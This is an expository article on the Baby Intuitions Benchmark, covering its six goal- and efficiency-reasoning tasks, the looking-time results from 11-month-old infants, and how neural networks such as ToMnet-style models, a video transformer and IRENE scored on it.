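# Brenden Lake's work on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and commonsense psychology in infants and machines

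## The question behind the benchmark and how its six tests work

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) is a collection of short, silent animations in which simple shapes move around a flat grid. It tests whether an observer has everyday expectations about why others act as they do, for example that they have particular goals and don't take detours for no reason. Psychologists call such expectations commonsense psychology, and experiments going back to the 1990s suggest that infants have much of it before their first birthday. Kanishk Gandhi, Gala Stojnić, Brenden Lake and Moira Dillon, all then at New York University, built BIB to find out whether machines have it too. Researchers can show the same videos to babies and neural networks and compare the two directly.

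In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) described the benchmark's animations and tested a first set of neural networks on them. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) added tests of 11-month-old infants, and Shannon Yasuda joined as a fifth author. Dillon, a psychologist, is the senior author of the 2023 paper and wrote its first draft. Lake, who held posts in psychology and data science, helped conceive the study, and he and Dillon obtained funding and supervised the work.

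A National Science Foundation award to Dillon paid for part of the work on BIB, and another part of the funding came from Machine Common Sense, a program that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding in 2018. According to Moore, Oakes and colleagues in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, some of the program's teams built AI systems meant to have the nonverbal common sense of infants and toddlers, while others built the tests. One of the testing teams created BIB.

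In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017), Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman had already made the case for starting with infants. They argued that people learn mostly by building causal models of the world, whereas the neural networks of the day mostly found patterns in data. They held that children start building these models with "start-up software" for reasoning about objects and other people, and that its early presence matters whether infants learn it or are born with it.

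### Violation of expectation

Infants cannot say what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) write in *Psychological reasoning in infancy* that the violation-of-expectation method relies on infants' natural tendency to look longer at events that go against their expectations than at events that confirm them. The experimenter shows one kind of event several times, then shows two different endings and compares the looking times. Choosing the endings takes the most skill, because infants also look longer at things that are merely new.

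Amanda Woodward's 1998 study tested whether infants notice which object a person reaches for or only where the arm goes. Infants watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. In one test event, the hand reached left as before, now to the bear; in the other, it reached right, to the ball. Infants who had noticed only where the arm went should find the rightward reach more novel. As Woo (2023) recounts in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, six- and nine-month-olds instead looked longer at the leftward reach for the bear. Woodward found a weaker effect of the same kind at five months. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy, so seeing something move to a toy was not enough to produce it.

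Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that infants might simply have associated the grasping hand with the grasped object. The result doesn't show that they thought the hand moved in order to get the ball.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995), which Csibra had co-written, comes closer to that. Infants watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The obstacle was then removed, and the small circle either made the same jump, now pointless, or went straight across. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, even though they had already been watching it. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump had never served any purpose. Infants in that version did not look longer at the jump after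 the obstacle was removed. Csibra reports that a later study with the same kind of animation found the effect at nine months as well. The infants seem to have connected the movement, the obstacle and the place where the movement ended.

BIB uses the same structure as these experiments. In a typical pair of test videos, the unexpected outcome looks much like what the observer has already seen but makes no sense given the goal or rationality of the agent (a shape that acts towards goals). The expected outcome looks less familiar but makes sense. Gandhi and colleagues see a further advantage in this for testing machines, because a wrong answer suggests that the model has relied on some surface feature that the designers built into the unexpected video.

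### One Goal-Directed episode

Each episode in BIB has eight familiarization trials, from which the observer can form an expectation, followed by a test. The Goal-Directed Task, which the 2021 paper calls the Preference Task, adapts Woodward's experiment to a grid seen from above.

Suppose the grid holds a heart in the upper left and a disc in the lower right. The agent, another plain shape without eyes or limbs, starts from the same spot and moves to the heart in all eight familiarization trials. Because the two objects stay in roughly the same places throughout, the observer can't tell from these trials whether the agent is going to the heart or to the upper left.

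At test, the heart and the disc have swapped places. In the expected outcome, the agent takes a new path to the heart at the lower right. In the unexpected outcome, it follows its old path to the upper left and reaches the disc.

An observer who tracks places will find the wrong video surprising in every episode, and one who has learned nothing about this agent will do no better than chance. The designers controlled the layouts so that the preferred object was not consistently the closer or the farther one, so assuming that agents go to the nearer object won't reliably work either. Only an observer who has linked the agent's movements to the heart itself should be right consistently. Csibra's reservation about the original study still applies, though. An observer could link an agent to an object without understanding that the agent moves in order to reach it, and the Goal-Directed Task alone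 cannot distinguish that link from that understanding.

### The other five tasks

The Multi-Agent Task tests whether an observer attributes a goal to a specific agent. One agent repeatedly chooses the same object while both objects appear in widely varying places, so location is no longer a clue. At test, either that agent or a new one goes to the other object. The observer should be more surprised when the original agent does this, because the observer hasn't seen what the new agent prefers. This pair of videos departs from the usual pattern because the expected video is the one that shows something visibly new, the second agent.

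The Inaccessible-Goal Task uses the same kind of familiarization. In both test videos, the agent then goes to the object it had always passed over. In one, it switches because fixed black barriers now surround its preferred object, and in the other it switches for no visible reason. Only the switch without a visible reason should be surprising.

The Efficient-Agent Task is based on the jumping circle experiment. The agent first takes the shortest available route around an obstacle to its object. At test, the obstacle is gone or other obstacles have replaced it, and the agent takes either an efficient or an inefficient path. Gandhi and colleagues made two versions of the inefficient path. One repeats the earlier detour exactly. For the other, they placed the object closer to the agent so that the inefficient path takes the same time as the efficient one. This prevents an observer from succeeding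 just by treating longer journeys as unexpected.

The Inefficient-Agent Task is awkward because it is unclear what an observer should expect of the agent. During familiarization, the agent follows the same curved paths as its efficient counterpart, but with no obstacles in the way. In 2021 the team held that an observer should then have no particular expectation about the agent. They scored a model as correct if it found an inefficient path more surprising from a previously rational agent than from a previously irrational one. By 2023 Stojnić and colleagues had left the matter open. Observers might have no expectation, or they might still expect the agent to behave sensibly once the surroundings change. The team cited the same 2017 study by Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke for the first view in 2021 and for the second in 2023. A machine's score on this task therefore depends on a judgement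 about infants that the benchmark's designers came to doubt.

The Instrumental-Action Task involves a tool. A green barrier surrounds the object; the agent fetches a key, inserts it in a lock, the barrier disappears, and the agent proceeds to the object. The observer should come to see the trip to the key as a means. The test has three variants:

- With no barrier at all, the agent goes straight to the object (expected) or to the key (unexpected).
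- With a barrier that stands somewhere harmless, the two outcomes are the same.
- In the last variant the agent goes to the key in both videos, and only in the expected one does the barrier actually block the object.

The crude rule "agents go straight to objects" gives the right answer in the first two variants. It doesn't help in the last, where the observer has to consider the barrier's effect. Averaging over all three can therefore make a model appear to understand tools when it does not.

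### Background training

An infant sees eight familiarization trials and then the test. A neural network with no previous training on grid worlds would be at a severe disadvantage, so BIB includes 28,000 simpler training episodes of nine clips each, or about 250,000 clips. Gandhi and colleagues call this background training a "generous stand-in" for the familiarization that infants get in the laboratory. They also allow models to have other training or built-in knowledge, much as infants already have months of experience.

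| Training task | Episodes | What happens | What differs at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Object | 10,000 | An agent travels to one object, which appears in varied places | There are two objects, or the barriers change |
| No-Navigation Preference | 10,000 | Two objects lie right beside the agent, which keeps choosing the same one | The agent has to travel to its choice |
| Single-Object Multiple-Agent | 4,000 | One object lies beside the agent; at some point another agent takes over | There are two objects, and the newcomer appears only at test |
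| Agent-Blocked Instrumental Action | 4,000 | A green barrier shuts the agent in; it uses the key to get out and goes to the object | The barrier surrounds the object |

Each training task leaves out something that the tests need. A model can learn from the Single-Object episodes how agents travel, and from the No-Navigation episodes that they stick to their choices, but no training episode shows an agent crossing the grid to the one it prefers of two objects. The Goal-Directed Task requires the model to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode. The tests also use the key and the barrier in a new way, so a model that has memorised "agents escape from green boxes" has to work out what a green box around something else means. The designers wanted to know how abstract a model's knowledge is, and tests that closely resembled the training episodes would not have shown this.

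The training episodes also contain only expected outcomes. If a network were trained on thousands of videos labelled "expected" and "unexpected", it could learn to sort them by any visual feature that happened to separate the two groups. Without unexpected examples, it has to learn what agents normally do and predict what comes next, so that its error is larger when an agent does something strange. Similarly, nobody labels events for infants.

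### From prediction errors to a score

The models that the team tested watch a test video step by step and predict either the next frame or the agent's next move. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest prediction error at any single step to measure how surprising the whole video was. This choice favours the models, if anything, because the alternatives they had tried, such as averaging over all steps, gave consistently lower scores. Presumably, averaging makes one unexpected move hard to detect among many steps that any model can predict.

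Write *S* for that largest error. For each episode there is one value for the expected video and one for the unexpected video, and

pairwise accuracy = (episodes in which *S*(unexpected) > *S*(expected)) ÷ (all episodes).

Each of the five evaluation tasks in the 2021 version, which counted the two efficiency tasks as one, has 1,000 such episodes. Guessing gives a score of 50%. A score far below 50% is a different kind of failure from a score near it. On the Goal-Directed Task, it means that the model has a definite expectation about places.

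Pairwise accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but coarse. It records which video had the larger prediction error but not how much larger, so a model whose error was very slightly higher for the unexpected outcome in every pair would score 100%. This matters most when a model should have little or no expectation, as in the Inaccessible-Goal Task when an agent's favourite object is out of reach. A model could have a large error on that video, a slightly larger one on the video where the agent switches objects even though its favourite is within reach, and still score 100%.

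Infants have no score comparable to a model's pairwise accuracy. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no metric on which infants' performance amounts to 100%. Researchers instead compare the looking times of a whole group and test whether the difference between outcomes is statistically reliable. For the direct comparison in 2023, Stojnić and colleagues therefore put the size of the models' errors and the infants' looking times on a standardised scale. A high pairwise accuracy means that a model orders the videos as the designers thought it should. Whether infants order them the same way has to be tested with infants, and on several of the six tasks the 11-month-olds did not.

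### Goals without beliefs

BIB covers one part of theory of mind, the attribution of mental states such as goals, perceptions and beliefs to others. It tests reasoning about goals and intentions, but not about what agents see or believe. The whole grid is visible from above, and the observer has to assume that the agent knows the full layout, including what lies behind a barrier. No BIB task follows the standard test of beliefs, in which an object moves while someone is away and the observer has to predict that the person will look for it in the old place. Gandhi and colleagues describe a benchmark for perceptions and beliefs as a natural extension of theirs. Lake and colleagues had ascribed to infants an intuitive psychology that included beliefs as well as goals, so BIB tests only part of the start-up software they described.

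An infant or a machine could even pass BIB's tests of efficient action without attributing any mental state to the agent. Csibra argues that infants may take what he and Gergely call a teleological stance, in which they check whether an action is an efficient way to reach an end state given the obstacles present. This reasoning uses an action, a situation and an outcome, but does not require the idea that the agent wants anything.

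## Looking-time experiments with 11-month-old infants

Most of the infant studies behind BIB had shown people, puppets or animated figures from the front or at an angle. In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues wrote that it was an open question how well people recognise plain shapes, without eyes or sounds, as agents with intentions. Stojnić and colleagues then tested 11-month-olds in two experiments, a small one with two of BIB's six tasks and a larger one with all six.

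### Testing over Zoom

The infants took part from home over Zoom. Caretakers closed their eyes and kept quiet to avoid influencing the child. Before each video, a swirling blob and a chime drew the infant's attention to the screen for five seconds. The video then played until the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed on screen for 60 seconds or until the infant had looked away for two seconds in a row, whichever came first. An experimenter watched the infant's face and recorded looking times live, without knowing which video was playing or which outcome came first. For the second experiment, another researcher recoded 48 of the sessions, also without that knowledge. The two sets of times had an intraclass correlation of 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement.

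Home testing has drawbacks, since screens and camera angles vary from family to family. Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, compared online and in-person versions of four studies, two of them with infants, and found no reliable difference in effect sizes. But with so few studies, their estimate for the effect of going online ranged from a loss of 0.67 standard deviations to a gain of 0.38, so they could have missed a considerable loss. They also mention an online study by Smith-Flores and colleagues in which infants reacted to violations of gravity but not to violations of solidity, which infants had reacted to in classic laboratory work. This is a slight worry for BIB, which relies on infants treating barriers as solid.

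### The first experiment

Experiment 1 included 26 infants, with 24 in each of the Goal-Directed and Efficient-Agent Tasks. It appears to be the pilot that Gandhi and colleagues described in a shorter version of the benchmark paper, because the sample and p-values match. The shorter version reports that infants in the Goal-Directed Task looked for an average of 8.5 seconds when the agent went to the other object and 5.3 seconds when it went to its usual one (p = .040). In the Efficient-Agent Task, they looked for an average of 12.5 seconds at the pointless detour and 8.0 seconds at the direct path (p = .016).

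In the published article, Stojnić and colleagues report the efficiency result as F(1, 23) = 2.60, p = .016, which appears to be an error. An F of 2.60 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .12, whereas a *t* of 2.60 gives .016. Most likely someone entered *t* in place of F, and the result still holds. Since F is the square of *t* in a comparison of two outcomes, the correct F would be about 6.76. The accepted manuscript has the same numbers, so the error did not arise in typesetting.

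The length of the videos is a bigger problem. In the pilot's efficiency task, the detour took longer than the direct path, and the experimenter timed looking from the start of the video, so infants had more to watch in the unexpected outcome. When the team timed looking from the end of the video, infants still looked longer at the unexpected outcomes, but neither difference was reliable (p = .090 for goals and .159 for efficiency). Gandhi and colleagues point out that this second measure misses any surprise during the movement itself, when infants can already see that an agent is heading for the wrong object. That is a fair point, but the longer looking in the efficiency task may still reflect the longer video. They said they would make the videos equally long in the final version.

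### All six tasks

In Experiment 2, the test videos within the Efficient-Agent Task were the same length, and the preferred object in the Goal-Directed Task was on the left for some infants and on the right for others. The team preregistered its design and analysis. It stopped collecting data when 32 infants had completed all six tasks. By then, 58 infants had contributed 288 usable sessions.

The team excluded another 39 sessions, or 11.9% of the total. Most had technical faults, poor video, or an infant who barely looked. The team excluded two after the fact because the infant had looked at one outcome for more than 40 seconds. The two researchers who identified these sessions did not know which task or outcome the looking times came from.

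| Task | Infants | F | p | Longer looking at | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | 48 | 4.09 | .049 | unexpected | 0.29 |
| Multi-Agent | 49 | 3.41 | .071 | expected | −0.26 |
| Inaccessible-Goal | 47 | 0.02 | .891 | about equal | 0.02 or less |
| Efficient-Agent | 47 | 7.72 | .008 | unexpected | 0.41 |
| Inefficient-Agent | 49 | 2.51 | .119 | unexpected | 0.23 |
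| Instrumental-Action | 48 | 0.03 | .853 | about equal | 0.03 or less |

The last column is calculated from the printed F values as √(F ÷ number of infants). It equals the average difference between the two outcomes divided by how much that difference varied from infant to infant.

Infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected outcome in the same two tasks as before. The efficiency result is firmer, especially now that the videos are of equal length. The goal result only just passes the usual threshold of .05. If the true effect is as small as 0.29, an exact repeat with 48 infants would pass that threshold only about half the time. The goal result would also fail a strict correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about .0083. It is believable because the pilot found the same thing and Woodward's experiments with reaching hands had already given reason to expect it.

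Across all six tasks combined, infants did not look reliably longer at the unexpected outcomes (p = .133). The evidence that the tasks differed from one another was borderline (p = .051). The results therefore support BIB's labels as a description of what 11-month-olds find surprising on only two of the six tasks.

### Explaining the other four results

In the Multi-Agent Task, infants tended to look longer at the outcome labelled expected, contrary to the prediction. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants may just have been interested in the new agent, which appears only in that outcome. Buresh and Woodward's 2007 study, which used human actors and found that infants tie goals to individuals, showed the new person in both test outcomes. In BIB's version, interest in the new agent would lengthen looking at one outcome and surprise at the original agent's switch would lengthen looking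 at the other, so the looking times can't establish whether infants expected goals to be specific to individual agents.

A second explanation applies to both this task and the Inaccessible-Goal Task, which rearrange the barriers between familiarization and test, whereas the Goal-Directed Task keeps the same grid throughout. Infants may have taken the new layout for a new place and not assumed that the agent would want the same thing there. The team cites work by Sommerville and Crane with ten-month-olds in support. In the Inaccessible-Goal Task, infants may also have been surprised simply to see an object suddenly walled in, which would have lengthened their looking at the supposedly expected outcome.

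The new-place explanation could still be right even though infants responded in the Efficient-Agent Task, where the barriers also change. Observers learn a particular agent's preference, perhaps only for one setting, whereas they could expect any agent to act efficiently anywhere. Stojnić and colleagues suggest changing the layout in the Goal-Directed Task to see how infants respond. If infants stopped responding, that would considerably strengthen the new-place explanation.

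In the Instrumental-Action Task, infants saw only the two simpler variants, with no barrier or a harmless one, and looked about equally long whether the agent went to the key or to the object. The team attributes this result to the key, a small shape that makes a wall vanish, because it resembles nothing in an infant's life. In earlier studies, infants had either watched people use tools with familiar effects, such as a cloth that brings a toy closer when pulled, or tried out a new tool themselves before watching. The team proposes adding a visible cue, such as a colour change, when the agent touches the tool, because similar cues have helped young infants understand other puzzling actions.

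In an earlier version of the paper, Stojnić and colleagues also wondered whether eight familiarization trials were enough for such a busy scene. Over those trials, 21 infants had cut their looking by half, the point at which many laboratory studies begin the test. These infants looked longer when the agent made the needless trip to the key (7.1 seconds versus 5.3), while the other 27 showed the opposite pattern (8.8 versus 10.0). The team had not planned this analysis and found no such relation in the other five tasks, so the result does little more than justify running a longer version.

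### Do infants expect efficiency by default?

The most ambitious claim in the 2023 paper is that infants expect agents to act efficiently by default, even an agent that has so far moved in needless curves. The direct evidence for this from BIB is weak. In the Inefficient-Agent Task, infants looked somewhat longer when such an agent took another inefficient path, but the difference was not significant (p = .119). The team also found no significant difference between this task and the Efficient-Agent Task (p = .484).

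The comparison found no difference, but this is weak evidence that there is none. By a rough calculation from the figures in the table, samples of this size would have missed the difference about half the time even if infants had no expectation about the inefficient agent. Stojnić and colleagues are careful about this when they discuss the infants, writing that the task may have produced the expectation only weakly or only in some of them. When they compare infants with machines, they drop this caution and write that infants "did attribute rational action to previously inefficient agents". They also seem to have developed this interpretation after the results came in, since in the earlier version, which already contains the data, they still say that observers of an inefficient agent should have no expectations.

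That version also reports an unplanned look at task order:

- The 23 infants who met the efficient agent first looked 3.6 seconds longer at its inefficient path than at its efficient one, but only 0.4 seconds longer in the inefficient agent's case.
- The 22 who met the inefficient agent first looked 2.7 seconds longer at its inefficient path, and 1.5 seconds longer in the efficient agent's case.

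The team suggests that seeing a sensible agent first helped infants recognise the other agent as different. Alternatively, infants may have found the test videos less interesting the second time, since the videos in the two tasks were identical except for the shapes and colours. In both groups, the effect was larger in whichever task came first. If infants did lose interest, the 2.7 seconds is the better guide to what they expect of an inefficient agent, and it supports the default, though it comes from only 22 infants.

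Better evidence comes from a study outside BIB, Liu and Spelke's *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (2017), which included three experiments with 20 infants each. Infants watched a red ball with eyes and a smile jump over barriers of varying height to reach a blue cone, always clearing them by the same margin. At test, the barrier was very low, and the ball made either a low jump or a high jump that infants had already seen. Infants looked longer at the high jump (16.2 seconds versus 11.4), even though it was familiar.

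In the second experiment, every barrier landed beyond the cone, so all the jumps were pointless, and infants looked about equally long at high and low ones. In the third, infants watched these pointless jumps and then, for the first time, saw a low barrier fall between the ball and the cone. They again looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds against 10.2, p = .011). Nothing the ball had done suggested that it would be efficient, so the infants must have already expected it to be. Liu and Spelke call this expectation an overhypothesis, a general assumption that guides what infants go on to learn about particular agents. They acknowledge that infants may be tracking only the length or indirectness of a path, and not effort in any richer sense.

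This is a clear effect of the kind that BIB did not find, but infants in the second and third experiments, who had watched the same inefficient agent, looked longer at the high jump only when a new obstacle stood in its way. Half of the versions of BIB's Inefficient-Agent Task also put a new obstacle between the agent and its object at test. From Liu and Spelke's results, one would expect infants to look longer in those versions, but Stojnić and colleagues found no sign that the obstacle made any difference (p = .872). With only about two dozen infants in each half, that isn't a refutation, but BIB's result does not reproduce the pattern that the team cites to explain it.

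Chuey and colleagues, including Liu, repeated the first of the three experiments over Zoom with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months and got the same result (19.7 seconds against 14.1, p = .012), but they did not repeat the third. Studies with 14-month-olds have since extended the general finding. Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, found that infants looked longer when two agents each acted efficiently but wasted effort as a pair. In *Better Together*, a 2024 study, infants looked longer when an agent reached its goal in a hard way than in an easy one (p = .018). There is thus good support for the claim that infants expect agents to act efficiently. Among these studies, the best evidence that they expect this even of agents with a record of inefficiency is still one experiment with 20 infants.

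### Does longer looking mean surprise?

These experiments rely on infants looking longer at what surprises them. Gandhi and colleagues note in their pilot report that developmental psychologists dispute this assumption, because infants sometimes look longer at familiar events. The objection applies especially to BIB because its unexpected videos are usually the more familiar ones, so infants could look longer at them simply because they prefer what is familiar.

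Earlier researchers addressed this with control conditions. Gergely and colleagues, and later Liu and Spelke, found that infants in these conditions did not look longer at familiar jumps that had been pointless from the start. The closest BIB comes to such a control is the Inefficient-Agent Task, but infants' looking there did not differ reliably from their looking in the Efficient-Agent Task. Either a default expectation of efficiency or a simple preference for familiar or curved paths would explain that result. The Goal-Directed Task has no control of this kind, such as Woodward's condition in which an inanimate object touched a toy.

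Some evidence counts against the familiarity account. Infants are usually thought to prefer familiar things while they are still processing them, so if the account were right, infants whose looking had not dropped by the end of familiarization should have shown the effect most strongly. Stojnić and colleagues found no such relation in five of the tasks, and in the Instrumental-Action Task these infants looked longer at the less familiar outcome.

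The choice of scale also matters, because a few infants look for a very long time, which skews the distribution and strongly affects the average. Liu and Spelke therefore analysed the logarithms of their looking times, which they found fitted a normal curve better. Stojnić and colleagues used raw seconds, as they had preregistered, and removed only the two most extreme sessions. Changing the scale could easily push a p-value of .049 above .05 or further below it. The team has put its data online, so anyone can run the analysis both ways.

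## Neural networks trained on the benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnić, Lake and Dillon based their first three networks on ToMnet, a "theory of mind" network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues published in 2018. They chose it because it learns only by watching, as infants do with BIB, whereas most reinforcement-learning methods need to control an agent or receive rewards.

All three networks work in two stages. The first stage condenses each familiarization trial into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, and averages the eight vectors into one summary of the agent. The second stage combines this summary with the current test frame and predicts what comes next. The networks differ in how they read the trials and what they predict:

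- BC-MLP uses behavioural cloning, which means learning to reproduce an agent's moves from examples. It encodes each frame and the move that went with it separately, then averages them, so it loses their order.
- BC-RNN also predicts moves, but a recurrent network reads the frames and moves in sequence and carries a memory from one step to the next.
- Video-RNN reads only frames, again in sequence, and predicts the whole next frame.

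If training goes well, the summary should contain something like "this agent goes to the heart". Nothing in the design guarantees it, though.

Two later teams tried to improve on these networks. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, tested a video transformer. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, introduced a network called IRENE and listed all five networks' scores together. The scores below are pairwise accuracies in percent, based on the largest prediction error in each video.

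| Task | IRENE | Transformer | Video-RNN | BC-RNN | BC-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | 48.5 | 80.8 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 |
| Multi-Agent | 74.9 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Inaccessible-Goal | 85.8 | 85.5 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Efficient-Agent, same detour | 98.1 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Efficient-Agent, equal times | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Inefficient-Agent (2021 pairs) | 85.7 | 34.1 | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
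| Instrumental, no barrier | 78.4 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental, harmless barrier | 52.4 | 91.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
| Instrumental, blocking barrier | 83.5 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |

### Good at paths, bad at goals

The original networks scored between 93% and almost 100% on efficient paths. Training had prepared them well for this, because no background episode shows an inefficient agent. They had trouble mainly with goals, scoring between 26% and 48% on the Goal-Directed Task.

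BC-MLP's score of 26.3% means that in about three out of four episodes it predicted the agent would return to the old place. The two recurrent networks scored close to chance for a different reason. Gandhi and colleagues found that these networks predicted a move to the nearer object in about 70% of trials, a rule that is right about half the time in BIB's layouts. The same bias hurt their performance on the Multi-Agent Task, because a network that ignores preferences has no basis for rating one agent's choice as more surprising than another's.

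These failures surprised the team, because the networks had done well on the training task in which an agent keeps choosing the same one of two adjacent objects. The agent barely has to move in that task, so the trials are short, and a recurrent network may not handle the longer videos in the tests. The problem would then lie in the network's memory and have little to do with goals. BC-RNN may also have learned the training task badly. In Stojnić and colleagues' 2023 paper, its performance on that task was an order of magnitude worse than BC-MLP's.

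Neither explanation applies to BC-MLP, which doesn't process sequences and had learned the task. In training, the two objects appeared in varied locations, so only the object's identity predicted the agent's choice. During familiarization in the Goal-Directed Task, location and identity both predict the choice, and BC-MLP relied on location.

The networks' better scores on the Inaccessible-Goal Task, 74% to 82%, don't show that they learned what the agent prefers. Stojnić and colleagues point out that the video network may have learned only that agents go to objects and that barriers block them. Its error would then be lower when a barrier surrounds one object, because the agent can reach only the other, and higher when both are open, because the network has to divide its prediction between them. Even so, the video network often predicted that the agent would go to the blocked object. Its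 score on this task also fell from 74.0% to 61.7% when the team used shapes that had not appeared in training.

On the Instrumental-Action Task, all three networks did nearly perfectly when there was no barrier and much worse when the barrier mattered. They had learned to expect agents to go straight to the object, the crude rule that the third variant was meant to expose.

### The video transformer

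A transformer uses attention to compare parts of its input directly with one another, so it does not have to carry everything in a running memory. These comparisons take a lot of computation for long videos. BIB episodes last up to two minutes, whereas video transformers usually work with clips of seven to ten seconds. Hein and Diepold therefore reduced each frame to a 21-by-21 grid and kept only the three patches that had changed most since the previous frame. Since little moves in BIB apart from the agent, these patches mostly follow the agent.

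The network predicts the agent's next position. During training it also had to predict the next frame, because transformers may otherwise ignore which agent is which. Hein and Diepold found that predicting the frame helped on tasks such as the Goal-Directed Task. The network has about 772,000 adjustable parameters, fewer than either behavioural-cloning network.

The network scored 80.8% on the Goal-Directed Task, or 82.1% when Hein and Diepold used the average error over a video instead of the largest. To find out what it relied on, they removed patches one at a time and measured how much its predictions changed. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential patch came from the last two frames of the familiarization trial, around when the agent reaches its object. The network also did almost as well with one familiarization trial as with all eight. It plausibly detects which object the agent ends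 up beside and predicts that the agent will end up there again. This is an advance on "go to the nearer object" and "go to the old place", but, as Csibra warned about Woodward's experiment, this kind of link between agent and object need not involve any idea of purpose.

The transformer did no better than chance on the Multi-Agent Task. This isn't surprising, because its training episodes with two agents contained only one object, so none showed two agents preferring different things. It also didn't reliably distinguish between the agents. When a new agent appeared, the network's predicted frame showed the familiar one in 27.9% of cases.

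Its Instrumental-Action score (84.7%, or 92.6% with average error) is less impressive than it looks. Hein and Diepold found that the network usually predicted that the key would vanish on the first step, although the agent had not picked it up. In 47% of cases it at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key, even though the key was mostly far away. It also often predicted that the green barrier would disappear towards the end, although nobody had unlocked it. These errors would make sense if the network had memorized the training videos, where the key is always next to the agent and the barrier has always gone by the time the agent reaches the object. The network had learned when things disappear in those videos, but apparently not that the key makes the barrier disappear.

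Hein and Diepold also trained simple linear models to read the positions of the agent, its goal, the key and the lock from the network's internal activity. They conclude that the transformer implicitly tracks these categories. The evidence is weaker for goals than for keys and locks, which were much easier to decode in the part of the network that predicts the agent's next step. Even the result for keys and locks may reflect the agent's position, because the agent spends long stretches waiting at the lock for the barrier to disappear.

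### IRENE

Bortoletto and colleagues changed the input as well as the network. Each BIB video comes with a data file that lists the items in every frame and their positions. From this file they built a graph for each frame, with one node per item. Each node records the item's type (such as "agent"), position, colour and shape, and the links between nodes record spatial relations such as whether two items are adjacent. Their model, IRENE, processes these graphs with a graph neural network, summarizes the familiarization trials with a transformer and predicts the agent's next position. The graphs therefore identify the agent for IRENE, whereas the video networks and infants have to work out which shape it is from the video.

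IRENE's scores are nearly the reverse of the transformer's. It reached 74.9% on the Multi-Agent Task, where every earlier network had been at chance, but only 48.5% on the Goal-Directed Task. (A second table in the same paper gives the Multi-Agent score as 79.4%, but the overall average that Bortoletto and colleagues report fits the lower figure.) They conclude that IRENE can bind preferences to specific agents, which is hard to reconcile with its apparent inability to tell what an agent prefers in the simpler Goal-Directed Task.

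A possible defence is that location is uninformative during familiarization in the Multi-Agent Task, so IRENE might learn the agent's preference there and still fail when location and object are correlated.

But one of the team's experiments counts against that reading. They trained a version of IRENE whose graphs recorded only the relations between neighbouring items, which often left the agent with no links. This version scored 98.2% on the Multi-Agent Task, better than the full network, but it was at chance on the Goal-Directed Task and scored only 32% and 38% on efficient paths. A network that predicts movement this badly is unlikely to have scored 98.2% by learning individual preferences. More likely, something about the new agent's appearance lowers the network's prediction error, since the two videos in each pair differ in which agent moves. The 2021 design includes videos that could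 test this, in which both agents go to the preferred object. The network's error should be lower for the first agent if it has learned that agent's preference, and lower for the new agent if the new agent's appearance explains the score.

The Multi-Agent result is also fragile. Bortoletto and colleagues retrained IRENE on every combination of the four training tasks. It scored about 81% on the Multi-Agent Task when trained on only the two-object and two-agent tasks, about 51% when the key-and-barrier task was added, and 75% when the single-object task was added as well. If the network understood that different agents want different things, its score should not depend on whether it was also trained on the key-and-barrier task.

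Training on the key-and-barrier task also involved a trade-off. IRENE scored 83.5% with a blocking barrier, the best of the five networks, but only 52.4% with a harmless one. Without that training task, it scored 92.7% with the harmless barrier and, judging from the published average, about 64% with the blocking barrier. Bortoletto and colleagues argue that IRENE loses points on the easier variants because it relies less on the shortcut of going straight to the object. They may be right, but a network that had learned what barriers do would succeed on both variants.

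### The comparison with infants

For the 2023 paper, Stojnić and colleagues gave the three original networks the videos that the infants had seen. After standardising the networks' prediction errors and the infants' looking times within each task, they calculated how far each network's average for the unexpected outcome was from the infants' average, across all six tasks. If *m* is the network's standardised average on a task and *u* is the infants',

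error = √(average of (*m* − *u*)² over the six tasks).

The video network had an error of 0.297, BC-RNN 0.319 and BC-MLP 0.492. Stojnić and colleagues also included a dummy model that scored zero on every task, meaning it had no expectations. Its error was 0.143, so it came closer to the infants than any of the networks. The researchers took the networks' high errors as a sign of little similarity between infants and networks.

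The dummy's win is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because a network can match the infants' pattern exactly and still lose. When *m* is always zero, the formula gives the typical size of the infants' own effects, which was only 0.143. A network with the infants' exact pattern across the six tasks, but with every effect three times as large, would have an error of 2 × 0.143, or 0.286, about the same as the video network's. Any network whose effects were more than twice as large as the infants' would lose to the dummy however well its pattern matched. BC-MLP's effects must have been at least that large to produce an error of 0.492, so it could not have beaten the dummy.

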